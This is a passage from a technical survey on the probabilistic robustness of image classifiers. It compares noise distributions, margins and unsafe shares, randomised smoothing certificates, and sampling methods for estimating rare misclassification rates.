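Dropping the sign changes the mean, but not helpfully. For a CIFAR-10 image at distance ε/100 from a flat l_2 boundary, the unsigned mean is about 0.017ε, well above the margin of 0.01ε. The increase comes entirely from the 29 percent of neighbours on the wrong side of the boundary, whose distances now raise the mean instead of lowering it.

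The mean signed margin changes with curvature. In the earlier example of a spherical boundary at distance ε/20 from an image, it is about 0.032ε if the boundary bends towards the image and 0.068ε if it bends away. These values differ by a factor of about two, while the unsafe shares differ by a factor of more than 400.

### How the distribution changes the answer

Probabilistic robustness depends on the distribution of the random changes. In high dimensions this dependence is hard to guess from drawings on paper.

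Nearly all of the ball's volume lies close to its surface, so drawing a random change from the surface instead of the whole ball makes almost no difference. Either way, the change is typically within a degree or two of perpendicular to the shortest path to the boundary, and its component along that path is about ε/√d, the ε/55 calculated earlier.

The next table gives the unsafe share for a single flat l_2 boundary in 3,072 dimensions. In it, σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value.

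| Distribution of the random change | Boundary at ε/√d | Boundary at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in the ball | 16% | about 10^−194 |
| Uniform on the surface | 16% | about 10^−194 |
| Gaussian, σ = ε/√d | 16% | about 10^−169 |
| Gaussian, σ = ε | 49% | 31% |

Han and colleagues note that high-dimensional Gaussian noise approaches a uniform distribution on a sphere of radius σ√d. If σ is ε/√d, that sphere is the surface of the epsilon-ball, which is why the first three rows agree at the nearer boundary. They differ by a factor of about 10^25 at the farther boundary, because roughly half of the Gaussian changes are slightly larger than epsilon and a few are larger still. No experiment could detect the difference between such tiny probabilities, but it matters when calculating them.

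The last row shows a more practical danger, which is that "Gaussian noise of size epsilon" is ambiguous. It could mean that the whole change has a typical length of epsilon, or that each pixel value changes by about epsilon. The second kind of noise is 55 times longer and crosses the farther boundary almost a third of the time.

The shape of the noise distribution on each pixel often matters less than the size of the noise. Han and colleagues show that their formula for flat boundaries also applies to many kinds of non-Gaussian noise in high dimensions, if the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. The effect on the score is then a sum of many small independent contributions, so it is approximately normal. This approximation fails if one pixel dominates the sum. In the one-pixel model, uniform noise crosses the boundary 25 percent of the time, and Gaussian noise with the same standard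 deviation crosses it 19 percent of the time.

Giraudon and colleagues prove that uniform noise in the l_infinity ball of radius ε crosses a flat boundary with probability at most exp(−r²/(2ε²)), where r is the Euclidean distance to the boundary. Their definition explicitly includes the noise distribution and is based on how large the noise can become before the probability of an error exceeds a chosen limit.

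Measurements on trained networks fit this picture. In PRBench, the normally trained CIFAR-10 network kept the correct label in 47 percent of trials under uniform noise with a radius of 0.12, but in 31 percent under Gaussian noise and 30 percent under Laplace noise. For the adversarially trained network, the figures were 94.9, 91.5 and 91.3 percent. Laplace noise produces more extreme values than Gaussian noise but gave nearly the same results, so the gap between these two and uniform noise probably comes mostly from a difference in standard deviation.

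Natural variations differ from all of these because they change many pixels in a coordinated way. Zhong and colleagues rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels in each direction, then measured the fraction that a network still classified correctly. In one example, a network labelled a photograph of a bird correctly until they rotated it, then labelled it an airplane, a cat or a dog depending on the angle. The label for another bird photograph from the same test set did not change at the same angles.

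These rotated and shifted images form a three-dimensional family inside a space of 3,072 dimensions. It has no volume, so uniform noise practically never produces a member of it. Most members also lie far outside the usual epsilon-balls, because shifting an image by even one pixel can greatly change the values along every sharp edge. The unsafe share for uniform noise therefore gives no direct information about rotations.

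### Is any distribution the right one?

The default is the uniform distribution, which gives regions of equal volume equal probability. Huang, Yang and colleagues defend volume as a reasonable measure because the unsafe points of a continuous network, apart from exact ties, fill some volume. But those points also have a positive probability under any distribution that gives every region of the ball a positive probability, so the argument doesn't favour the uniform one. Uniformity also depends on how the image is encoded, because brightness values that are uniform on one scale are no longer uniform after a nonlinear change of scale, even though the pictures are the same.

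In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that uniform and Gaussian noise are "merely illustrative" choices. They think whoever assesses a model should in principle justify the noise distribution with evidence from the application, but that this is often infeasible. They propose taking the lowest probabilistic robustness over a set of permitted distributions. To estimate it, they train a small network to produce noise, within a fixed l_infinity ball, that makes the classifier fail as often as possible.

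For one CIFAR-10 network and a radius of 16/255, probabilistic robustness was 97.2 percent under uniform noise and 95.3 percent under Gaussian noise, but 76.3 percent under the learned noise. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was zero. So a network that looks almost perfectly robust to standard noise can be much less robust to noise drawn from another distribution in the same ball.

This approach still requires a choice, because the result depends on which distributions are permitted. Wang and colleagues prove that if every distribution on the ball is permitted, the measure becomes the worst case again, since one of those distributions puts all its probability on a single adversarial example. Their search also does not reliably find the minimum. Noise that can adapt to each image should be at least as harmful as noise that cannot, since it could also be the same for every image. Yet in one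 comparison, estimated robustness was 84.2 percent for noise that adapted to the image and 73.3 percent for noise that did not. The estimates are therefore better read as upper limits on the lowest robustness within each set.

The main reply to the argument that no distribution is privileged is that an application can supply one. Mangal and colleagues observe that real inputs come from distributions that no adversary controls. For a fixed camera, an engineer could photograph the same scene many times, measure how the pixel values vary and use that variation as the noise. The engineer could then use the unsafe share to predict how often the decision fails in use, and check the prediction. Wang and colleagues note that noise can be stronger in dark regions, and motion blur depends on how fast an object moves, so the noise may have to differ from image to image. This makes the distribution harder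 to specify but no more arbitrary.

The reply works less well for the l_p balls in which Ngnawé and colleagues state the open problem. Those balls usually represent the options of an adversary, who does not draw changes at random. A crude attacker who tried random changes until one worked would need, on average, a number of attempts equal to one divided by the unsafe share, or about six if that share is 16 percent. But such an attacker also chooses the noise distribution, and would switch to a more harmful one after finding it.

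## How much do the margin and the average say about each other?

In one simple case, the l_2 margin and the average carry the same information. Suppose that a single flat boundary lies at distance r from an input, and that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ on each pixel value. The component of the noise towards the boundary is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of dimensions, and the decision changes when it exceeds r. This gives a formula for each quantity in terms of the other:

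unsafe share = Φ(−r/σ)

r = −σ Φ⁻¹(unsafe share)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A boundary at distance 2σ gives an unsafe share of 2.3 percent, and one at 3σ gives 0.13 percent. Conversely, if noise with σ = 0.1 changes the decision 1 percent of the time, the margin is 0.23. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in this and the following examples.

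With several flat boundaries, the average still gives a close estimate of the margin, but the reverse estimate is less precise. In a ten-class problem with nine flat boundaries, a margin of r puts the unsafe share between Φ(−r/σ) and nine times that value. This ninefold range in the share corresponds to only a small range in distance, because Φ falls so steeply. If the unsafe share is 1 percent at σ = 0.1, the margin must lie between 0.23 and 0.31. Real boundaries are not exactly flat, so the usefulness of these formulas depends on how much the curvature matters.

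### Random directions and the shortest path

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compared the margin with the distance to the boundary in a random direction. If the boundary is flat and the input has d dimensions, only about 1/√d of a random step's length points towards the boundary, so the distance in a random direction is about √d times the margin. This ratio is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and almost 400 for an ImageNet photograph of the usual size, which has about 150,000 dimensions.

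They also studied an intermediate case, in which an adversary searches for the smallest successful change within a random subspace of m dimensions. That change is about √(d/m) times as large as the margin. An adversary confined to 1 percent of the dimensions therefore needs a change only about ten times the margin, and a change of that size may still be too faint to notice.

Fawzi and colleagues extend these results to curved boundaries by assuming that the boundary between each relevant pair of labels is smooth and only slightly curved. They measure curvature at each point by the largest ball that touches the boundary there and fits on either side of it. The smallest such ball over the whole boundary must have a radius of at least 5d/m times the distance to that boundary, multiplied by a constant that is close to 1 for large m and much larger for small m. For a single random direction and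 a CIFAR-10 image, the radius must exceed 15,000 margins. The spherical boundary in the earlier example had a radius of only 560 margins, so it is far too curved for the theorem to apply.

The measured distances fit the prediction well. Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For each of 1,000 images, they drew a new random subspace and divided the distance to the boundary within it by the predicted distance, √(d/m) times the margin. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the input dimensions. They did not tabulate the ratio for single random directions, which are closest to ordinary noise.

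The ratio also varied between images. In the smallest subspaces, its standard deviation was 0.19 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 to 0.08 on the two ImageNet networks. With a flat boundary, the random choice of subspace alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet. Some of the remaining variation may come from error in the search for the nearest boundary point, and some probably reflects real differences between neighbourhoods. Such differences can have a disproportionate effect on the average. If a flat boundary is three standard deviations of the noise away, moving it by 8 percent changes the unsafe share by a factor of about two.

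Fawzi and colleagues took the close fit as evidence that the boundaries are nearly flat. They supported this with two-dimensional slices through the input space because they considered the curvature too difficult to estimate. Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature and found much less of it in random subspaces than in those that an attack had selected. This helps explain why the flat prediction works in random subspaces. The prediction may still fail for noise in all dimensions at once, where many small curvatures can add up.

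### What the average implies about the neighbours

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which describes what happens when an unsafe region grows, connects the average to distances without assuming anything about the boundary. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) uses it as the main tool in its proofs.

Let μ be the unsafe share under Gaussian noise, and suppose that it is below one half. Now enlarge the unsafe region by adding every point within distance t of it. The probability that a noisy neighbour lies in the enlarged region is at least

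Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ)

Of all shapes with the same area, a disc has the shortest edge, so it gains the least area when a thin border is added. Similarly, of all regions with the same share under Gaussian noise, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least when enlarged. A half-space with an unsafe share of μ begins at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the original input. Enlarging it by t moves its edge t closer, so the flat-boundary formula gives the expression above.

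If t equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the expression is one half, so at least half of the noisy neighbours are unsafe or within t of an unsafe point. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1 percent, t is 0.23. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that this is small compared with the noise. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 from the original, about 24 times that distance.

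The same inequality limits the share of ε′-robust neighbours, one of the four averages defined earlier. If robust neighbours must also keep the original decision, this share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) − ε′/σ). With σ = 0.1 and 1 percent of neighbours unsafe, at most 0.4 percent of all neighbours can be more than 0.5 from the unsafe region. A classifier can therefore give the right answer for 99 percent of noisy images while almost all of those images have adversarial examples nearby.

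None of this limits the distance from the original image to the boundary. Suppose the unsafe region is everything outside a sphere centred on a CIFAR-10 image, and 1 percent of the noisy neighbours fall outside the sphere. The sphere's radius, and therefore the image's margin, must be about 5.71. That is about 25 times the margin the image would have with a flat boundary and the same unsafe share. But nearly all the neighbours lie in a thin layer just inside the sphere, and the median neighbour is only about 0.17 from the unsafe region, as the inequality requires.

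The margin can also be much smaller than the flat prediction if a thin spike reaches almost to the image. So an unsafe share of 1 percent is compatible with any margin from almost zero to 5.71. Only measurements can show where trained networks fall in this range.

### Measured distances and the flat prediction

Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1 percent of noisy versions, then used a gradient-based attack to look for the nearest misclassified point. If the boundary is flat, the distance to this point should be 2.33 times the noise level.

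Most images were close to this prediction. Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect from the networks' errors in noise, without assuming that the boundary behaves strangely. Their plots group the images in batches of 50 and show medians with the middle half of the values, so they are better evidence about the overall trend than about how much two images with the same margin can differ.

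The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts. Its neighbourhoods were therefore more unsafe than a single flat boundary at the measured distance would make them. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the boundary, which on its own should reduce the deviation. But they also found that it usually increases the number of different labels near an image, and several flat boundaries would produce a deviation in the direction that Ford and colleagues observed. The attack may also have missed closer errors on this network.

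Training on noisy images and adversarial training each improved both quantities. Noise training had a larger effect on the tolerated noise level, and adversarial training had a larger effect on the distance to the nearest error. The margin and the average are closely related on these networks, but training can change their ratio.

The prediction can be far off for a single image. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1 percent of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a distance of about 0.25 to the poodle region, and an attack aimed at that region found a point at 0.19. An attack that accepted any wrong label found a point labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the boundary with the indri region were flat, 38 percent of the noisy images would carry that label. Ford and colleagues do not report how many did,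 but the example shows why the error rate for one wrong label cannot be used to estimate the distance to the nearest wrong label.

MNIST was an exception to the trend. An adversarially trained MNIST network was robust to small l_infinity changes, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2 percent, against 96.9 percent for a normally trained network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a violation of the flatness assumption. The network appears to have learned to threshold pixel values, which removes small changes but does not help with large ones.

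They also tested the isoperimetric inequality by drawing 1,000 noisy versions of each image and attacking every one. For all five networks in this test, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error was close to the maximum that the inequality allows. From the noisy images, then, the misclassified region looks much like a half-space. This agrees with the first experiment, but the sphere example shows that this result alone would not establish anything about the original image's margin.

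### Turning the average into a classifier

An average over noise can guarantee a minimum margin if one changes which classifier makes the decision. In randomised smoothing, the new classifier adds Gaussian noise to an input many times, asks the original classifier for a label each time, and returns the most common one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the original classifier gives the winning label to a share p of the noisy versions, and p is above one half, then no change with an l_2 size below

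R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed decision. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is 1.16.

The proof again uses a half-space. Suppose an adversary moves the input by δ. The smoothed decision is safe as long as the winning label keeps more than half of the votes. Among all original classifiers that give this label the same share p before the move, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the input. The move brings the input closer to this boundary by ‖δ‖₂, so the share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which is above one half if ‖δ‖₂ < R. Since this is the worst case, the guarantee applies to every original classifier with the same p.

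A lemma used in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives a shorter proof. When an input moves by an l_2 distance t, the quantity σΦ⁻¹(p) changes by at most t, just as the margin does. Since this quantity is zero when p is one half, an input where it equals 1.16 is at least 1.16 from any point where the winning label has lost its majority.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is the largest possible if only p is known about the original classifier. For a two-class classifier with a flat boundary, smoothing does not change any decisions, and R is exactly the original margin.

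For other boundaries, the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. If a thin spike comes within 0.001 of an image, the original classifier has a margin of at most 0.001. The spike contains almost none of the noisy versions, so p can still be 0.99 and the smoothed classifier can have a certified radius of 1.16. An adversary can still use the spike to attack the original classifier.

Smoothing can also reduce the margin. In the sphere example with σ = 0.1, the margin falls from 5.71 to about 1.4, because the noisy versions already lie close to the sphere and a short move pushes more than half of them outside. The certified radius R is 0.23. It is a lower bound on both margins here only because of the sphere's shape. In general, R is not a lower bound on the original margin.

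In practice, the original network usually changes too. Images with strong noise look very unlike ordinary photographs, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that existing methods for speeding up certification still rely on such training. A certified radius from one of these systems may therefore describe a network whose weights and decision rule both differ from the original's.

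More noise gives larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.25 to certify correct decisions at a radius of 0.5 for 49 percent of test images, with an overall accuracy of 67 percent. With σ = 1, they certified 12 percent at a radius of 3, and overall accuracy fell to 44 percent. These certificates also depend on an estimate of p from random samples, so each has a small probability of being wrong, which Cohen and colleagues limited to 0.1 percent. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a method with deterministic guarantees, argues that even this probability is too high when security requires absolute certainty.

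### Why l_infinity is harder

The certificate becomes much weaker in the l_infinity norm. A change of up to t in every pixel value can have an l_2 length of t√d, so an l_2 radius of R guarantees only an l_infinity radius of R/√d. With R = 1.16, this is about 5/255 for a CIFAR-10 image and less than 1/255 for an ImageNet photograph. Certifying the commonly used radius of 8/255 on ImageNet with p = 0.99 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 5, which is five times the range of a pixel value. No network could recognise an image through that much noise.

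Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give equally natural guarantees for other norms, but later results for l_infinity were discouraging. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that any noise distribution that certifies a fixed l_infinity radius for every possible original classifier must have a variance that grows in proportion to d for at least 99 percent of the pixel values. Its standard deviation must therefore grow like √d, as it does with Gaussian noise.

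Their argument starts from two clouds of noisy images, one around the original input and one around an altered input. If the clouds barely overlapped, some classifier could give them different labels, and the smoothed decision would change. The clouds must therefore overlap heavily for every permitted change. In the l_infinity ball, some of these changes are very long in l_2, so the clouds have to be very wide. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) similarly concludes that, among noise distributions that are independent and identically distributed across pixels, Gaussian noise has essentially the best possible dependence on d.

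Recent work still has this limitation. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) uses different amounts of noise for different pixels, which improves certification considerably in its experiments. Its formula for Gaussian noise and the l_infinity norm still divides by √d. The paper also lists a distribution whose certified radius does not explicitly depend on d, but the noise grows with d. For a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with p = 0.99, the standard deviation of this noise on each pixel value would be about 14, compared with 0.75 for Gaussian noise.

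Their list includes uniform noise in an l_infinity ball, which is the most direct way to average over an epsilon-neighbourhood. If 99 percent of the points in such a ball around a CIFAR-10 image get the same label, the certified l_infinity radius is only about 0.04 percent of the ball's radius. For a ball of radius 8/255, that is a small fraction of one brightness step. So even after smoothing, a high average over the ball guarantees almost nothing about the worst case inside it.

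*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) assumes an attacker with an l_infinity budget but certifies an l_2 radius, and it warns against treating the result as a full l_infinity certificate.

The impossibility results apply only to guarantees that must hold for every original classifier and that use the vote shares alone. This generality is also smoothing's main attraction. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that it makes smoothing applicable to any classifier without modification. A certificate that also used information about a particular network's boundary could be stronger, but someone would first have to obtain that information and prove it correct.

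## How is the average computed, and what does it cost?

The simplest way to estimate an unsafe share is to draw random points from the neighbourhood, run the classifier on each one and count how often the decision changes. This is plain Monte Carlo sampling, which randomised smoothing also uses to count its votes. The computation is measured in evaluations, meaning passes of an input through the network, and the number needed depends on the precision required.

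### Plain sampling

For n independent random points, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the observed fraction differs from the true unsafe share by t or more. It is at most

2 exp(−2nt²)

For t = 0.01, this falls to 1 percent at n = 26,492, so about 26,500 evaluations are enough to estimate the unsafe share around one input to within one percentage point, with 99 percent confidence. This number doesn't depend on the number of dimensions or the shape of the boundary. Each random point is either safe or unsafe, so the task is the same as estimating the bias of a coin.

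The attack combinations that Scionis and colleagues recommend for estimating a margin use 4,000 to 12,000 passes per image, which is not far from the 26,500 evaluations needed to estimate the average around one image. Webb and colleagues needed about an hour for 5 million evaluations of a DenseNet, a convolutional network, with about 2 million parameters. At that speed, 26,500 evaluations take 19 seconds, and repeating them for 10,000 test images takes a little over two days. Estimating the average over a whole dataset takes much less computation, because one random neighbour of each of 26,500 randomly chosen images is enough for the same precision.

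The smaller the share of failures, the more evaluations are needed to estimate it. If the true share is p, the probability of seeing no failures among n points is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 1 percent once n exceeds about 4.6/p. Measuring a small share precisely takes more evaluations than showing that it is small. The standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is about 1/√(np), so reducing it to 10 percent of p requires about 100/p evaluations.

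| Result for one input | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| The share to within 0.01, with 99 percent confidence | 26,500 |
| The share to within 0.001, with 99 percent confidence | 2.6 million |
| Evidence that the share is below 10^−6, with 99 percent confidence | 4.6 million without a failure |
| A share of 10^−6, with a standard error of 10 percent | 100 million |
| A share of 10^−12, with a standard error of 10 percent | 10^14 |

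Simple boundaries easily produce shares this small. If a CIFAR-10 image lies at an l_2 distance of ε/10 from a single flat boundary, about 10^−8 of its ε-ball is unsafe. A sample of 26,500 points would almost certainly contain no failures, as it would if the image were ε-robust. The difference is unimportant for many purposes, but a camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes almost a billion a year, so a failure rate of 10^−8 would mean about ten failures a year.

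### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the points from a different distribution, under which failures are common, and weights each failure to correct for the change. The weight is the point's probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the new one.

Moving the centre of the noise to the nearest boundary point can mean far fewer evaluations. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and a single flat boundary lies five standard deviations away. The unsafe share is then 2.9 × 10^−7, and plain sampling needs about 350 million evaluations to estimate it with a relative standard error of 10 percent. With the centre moved, half the samples fall on the unsafe side, and about 570 evaluations are enough.

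But shifting the noise requires knowing where the boundary is. An attack may find the nearest boundary point but miss other unsafe regions. If there were a second flat boundary at the same distance on the opposite side, the shifted noise would almost never reach it. The estimate would then be half the true value, and the samples would show no sign of the error.

Importance sampling becomes unreliable in high dimensions if the new distribution isn't aimed at a particular region. Making Gaussian noise only 10 percent stronger in each of 3,072 coordinates gives importance weights with an average of 1 and a variance of about 10^20, so a few extremely rare samples would dominate the result. Webb and colleagues rejected methods that rely on importance sampling because they scale poorly with the number of dimensions.

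### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues instead adapted multilevel splitting, which physicists developed around 1950 to estimate how often particles penetrate a barrier. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely events.

The method needs a measure of how close each point is to failing. For a classifier, this can be the original label's lead, which is its score minus the highest score of any other label. The lead is positive at safe points and negative at unsafe ones.

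The algorithm starts with, say, 10,000 random points from the neighbourhood and keeps the 10% with the smallest leads. The largest lead among these becomes the first level. The algorithm copies the remaining points until there are 10,000 again, then moves every copy by a long series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would raise the lead above the level or leave the neighbourhood. After enough steps, the copies are spread across the part of the neighbourhood where the lead is no higher than the level, and the next round can begin.

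Each full round multiplies the estimate by one tenth. When a tenth or more of the points in a round are unsafe, the algorithm instead multiplies by the exact unsafe fraction and stops. After six full rounds and a final round in which 30 percent of the points are unsafe, the estimated unsafe share is 0.1^6 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^−7.

The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of 1/p, while the number of evaluations needed for plain sampling grows with 1/p. With 10,000 points and 1,000 steps per point, as in one of Webb and colleagues' experiments, each round of moves takes up to 10 million evaluations. For p = 10^−6, the total is about 50 million, half of what plain sampling needs for similar accuracy. For p = 10^−12, it is about 110 million, compared with 10^14 for plain sampling.

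If no point in the neighbourhood is unsafe, the levels approach zero without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop and report zero when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. In an experiment on MNIST, they set this minimum to e^−250, or about 10^−109.

The first test of splitting used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already settled 500 properties of this network, 172 of which had violations. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion points missed those of eight properties. Splitting took about three seconds per property, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

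On image classifiers, splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two. The tests included fully connected networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the DenseNet for CIFAR-100. The DenseNet comparison used 5 million plain samples, so it could not check failure shares much below 10^−6.

The estimates of the smaller shares depend on how well the points spread out between rounds. Webb and colleagues note that the estimate is unbiased if every round starts with a perfect sample from the remaining region, but a limited number of random steps only approximates one. They needed more steps on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which has about a quarter as many dimensions.

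Spreading is hardest when the unsafe region is a separate pocket. If the lead falls only very close to the pocket, the early rounds may discard every point near it, and the remaining points may never reach it. The method would then report a share that is too small, or zero.

### Deciding with two points

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, reduce the computation by testing only whether the unsafe share is below a critical value chosen in advance. Their algorithm often uses just two points. At each iteration, it discards the point with the larger lead, copies the other, and moves the copy by a few dozen random steps without letting its lead rise above that of the discarded point.

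If every moved copy is a fresh random draw from the remaining region, the number of discards before all N points are unsafe follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of N ln(1/p). Many discards with some points still safe are therefore evidence that p is small. The algorithm certifies the input if at least one point is still safe after a set number of discards. Tit and colleagues choose this number so that an input whose share equals the critical value would pass with a probability of, say, 1 percent.

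With two points, the formula gives 42 discards for a critical value of 10^−6, 64 for 10^−10 and 167 for 10^−30. At 40 moves per discard, a critical value of 10^−6 takes about 1,700 evaluations, compared with 4.6 million for plain sampling, and 10^−30 takes about 6,700.

Two points give only a crude estimate of the share itself. If the true value is 10^−10, the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of up to about 30. Reducing the standard error to 10 percent would take about 2,300 points and 2 million evaluations, far fewer than the 10^12 evaluations plain sampling would require.

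Tit and colleagues tested the method on 100 correctly classified images for each of two ImageNet networks, MobileNet and ResNet50. They used uniform noise in l_infinity balls and a critical value of 10^−15. At a radius of 0.02, the method certified 71 percent of the images for MobileNet and 81 percent for ResNet50. At 0.06, it certified 50 and 59 percent. It used an average of between 1,000 and 1,600 evaluations per image, far fewer than plain sampling needs for an error of one percentage point.

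The 1 percent error limit holds only if the moved copies are fresh draws. Tit and colleagues prove that the copies approach fresh draws as the number of moves grows, but they don't prove that 20 or 40 moves are enough for a particular network.

Tit and colleagues' own experiments give some reason for caution. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, consists of 45 small networks with five inputs each. They checked five properties of every network with a critical value of 10^−50 and compared the results with those of a complete verifier. Their method certified all 107 cases that the verifier had proved safe, but also nine that the verifier had found unsafe. All ten repetitions gave the same decisions.

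Tit and colleagues explain that the critical value was not low enough, which implies that the unsafe regions in these nine cases had shares below 10^−50. That is strangely small for a region in five dimensions, because a cube with that share would have sides one ten-billionth as long as the input range, too small for single-precision numbers to resolve. Some violations may lie on surfaces with no volume, but the moving points may also have missed larger regions.

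### Following the gradient

Random steps are inefficient because most directions in a high-dimensional space barely change the lead. A neural network's gradient gives the direction in which the lead falls fastest, and computing it takes little extra time. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, by Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), uses the gradient to move the points.

The method replaces the sharp levels with weights that decrease smoothly as the lead grows. A safe point with lead V has weight exp(−βV), and an unsafe point has weight 1. At β = 0 all points count equally, and as β increases the safe points count for less. Each small increase in β is an importance-sampling step between two similar distributions, which avoids the very large weights that a single large step would produce.

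Between increases, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves the points. It gives each point a random push and calculates its path as if the point were a ball rolling over a landscape whose height depends on V. Points therefore tend to roll towards unsafe regions. An acceptance test corrects for errors in the calculated path, so the points still follow the intended distribution.

Tit and colleagues compared this method with Webb and colleagues' splitting code, counting each gradient calculation as two evaluations.

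| Network and noise | Reference value for the unsafe share |
|---|---|
| MNIST network with two hidden layers, radius 0.18 | 1.7 × 10^−7 |
| The same network, radius 0.15 | 2.7 × 10^−16 |
| ResNet18 on ImageNet, radius 0.01 | 1.1 × 10^−8 |
| MobileNetV2 on ImageNet, radius 0.13 | 3.2 × 10^−11 |

The noise was uniform in an l_infinity ball. ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters and MobileNetV2 about 3.4 million. The gradient method came close to the reference values with at most a few hundred thousand evaluations per run, while plain sampling would need about 3 × 10^12 evaluations to reach a standard error of 10 percent for the MobileNetV2 image.

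On MNIST at radius 0.15, splitting needed at least 500 random steps per round to approach the reference value, while the gradient method needed about ten or fewer. With fewer steps, splitting's estimates were much too small. For the ResNet18 image, splitting returned zero even at the settings that used the most computation, while the gradient method estimated a failure rate of about one in a hundred million.

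Tit and colleagues had no other way of finding the true share, so they obtained the reference values by running their own method with many more points and moves. The values are therefore not independent measurements. On MNIST, the other methods converged to the same value when given enough steps, which is good evidence that it is correct. The ImageNet values have less support, and they come from only one image per network.

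The theoretical guarantee is also limited. The estimator is unbiased, so its average over infinitely many runs is the true share, but this doesn't ensure that any single run is accurate. For example, an estimator that returns zero in 99 runs out of 100 and 100 times the true share in the other is also unbiased. Tit and colleagues acknowledge that rare-event estimates tend to be too low for this reason. They prove that the error goes to zero as the number of points grows, but they leave a bound on the error for a fixed number of points to future work. The two-point method has such a bound under its idealised assumption.

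### Certain bounds on the share

Verification can replace these statistical estimates with proofs. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fast certificates described earlier, which bound each unit's output with straight lines. For a given l_infinity ball, these certificates give a linear function of the input that never exceeds the original label's lead over one competing label. Wherever in the ball this function is positive, the competing label cannot win.

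Let μ be the value of this function at the original input and a its vector of weights. The ordinary certificate considers the worst change in the ball and requires μ > ε‖a‖₁. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, symmetric around zero and never larger than ε, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit on the share of the ball where the competitor wins:

share ≤ exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖a‖₂²))

To keep this below 0.01 percent, μ must be at least 4.3 ε‖a‖₂. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image have equal weights, ‖a‖₁ is 28 times ‖a‖₂, so the worst-case requirement on μ is about 6.5 times as large as the probabilistic one. With ten classes, one can add up the limits for the nine competing labels.

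The calculation takes almost no more computation than the ordinary certificate, and Weng and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop. The 99.99 percent they call a "confidence" is the share of perturbations certified as safe. For bounded noise, the certificate is a proof, with no sampling error.

The gains were much smaller than one would expect from the factor of 6.5. With the better of two bounding techniques, the certified radius rose from 0.032 to 0.056, or 76 percent, for an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 units, and by 34 percent for one with four layers. For a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 units, it rose 16 percent, from 0.0023 to 0.0026. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, both radii are smaller than one step of brightness.

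Lowering the certified safe share from 99.99 to 5 percent increased the radius on the CIFAR-10 network only from 0.00264 to 0.00265. The linear function therefore limits the radius. It has to stay below the lead everywhere in the ball, so it becomes looser as the ball grows. Slightly beyond that radius, it is no longer positive even at the original image, and the method certifies nothing.

The version for Gaussian noise is not a strict guarantee. The linear function is valid only inside the ball, and Weng and colleagues limit the noise so that each pixel stays inside with at least 99.7 percent probability. But with 784 independent pixels, all stay inside only about 12 percent of the time.

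### Counting unsafe inputs

Calculating the unsafe share exactly is harder than deciding whether any unsafe point exists. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) study networks whose inputs can take only finitely many values, as they do on a computer. The unsafe share is then the number of unsafe inputs in the region divided by the total number of inputs there.

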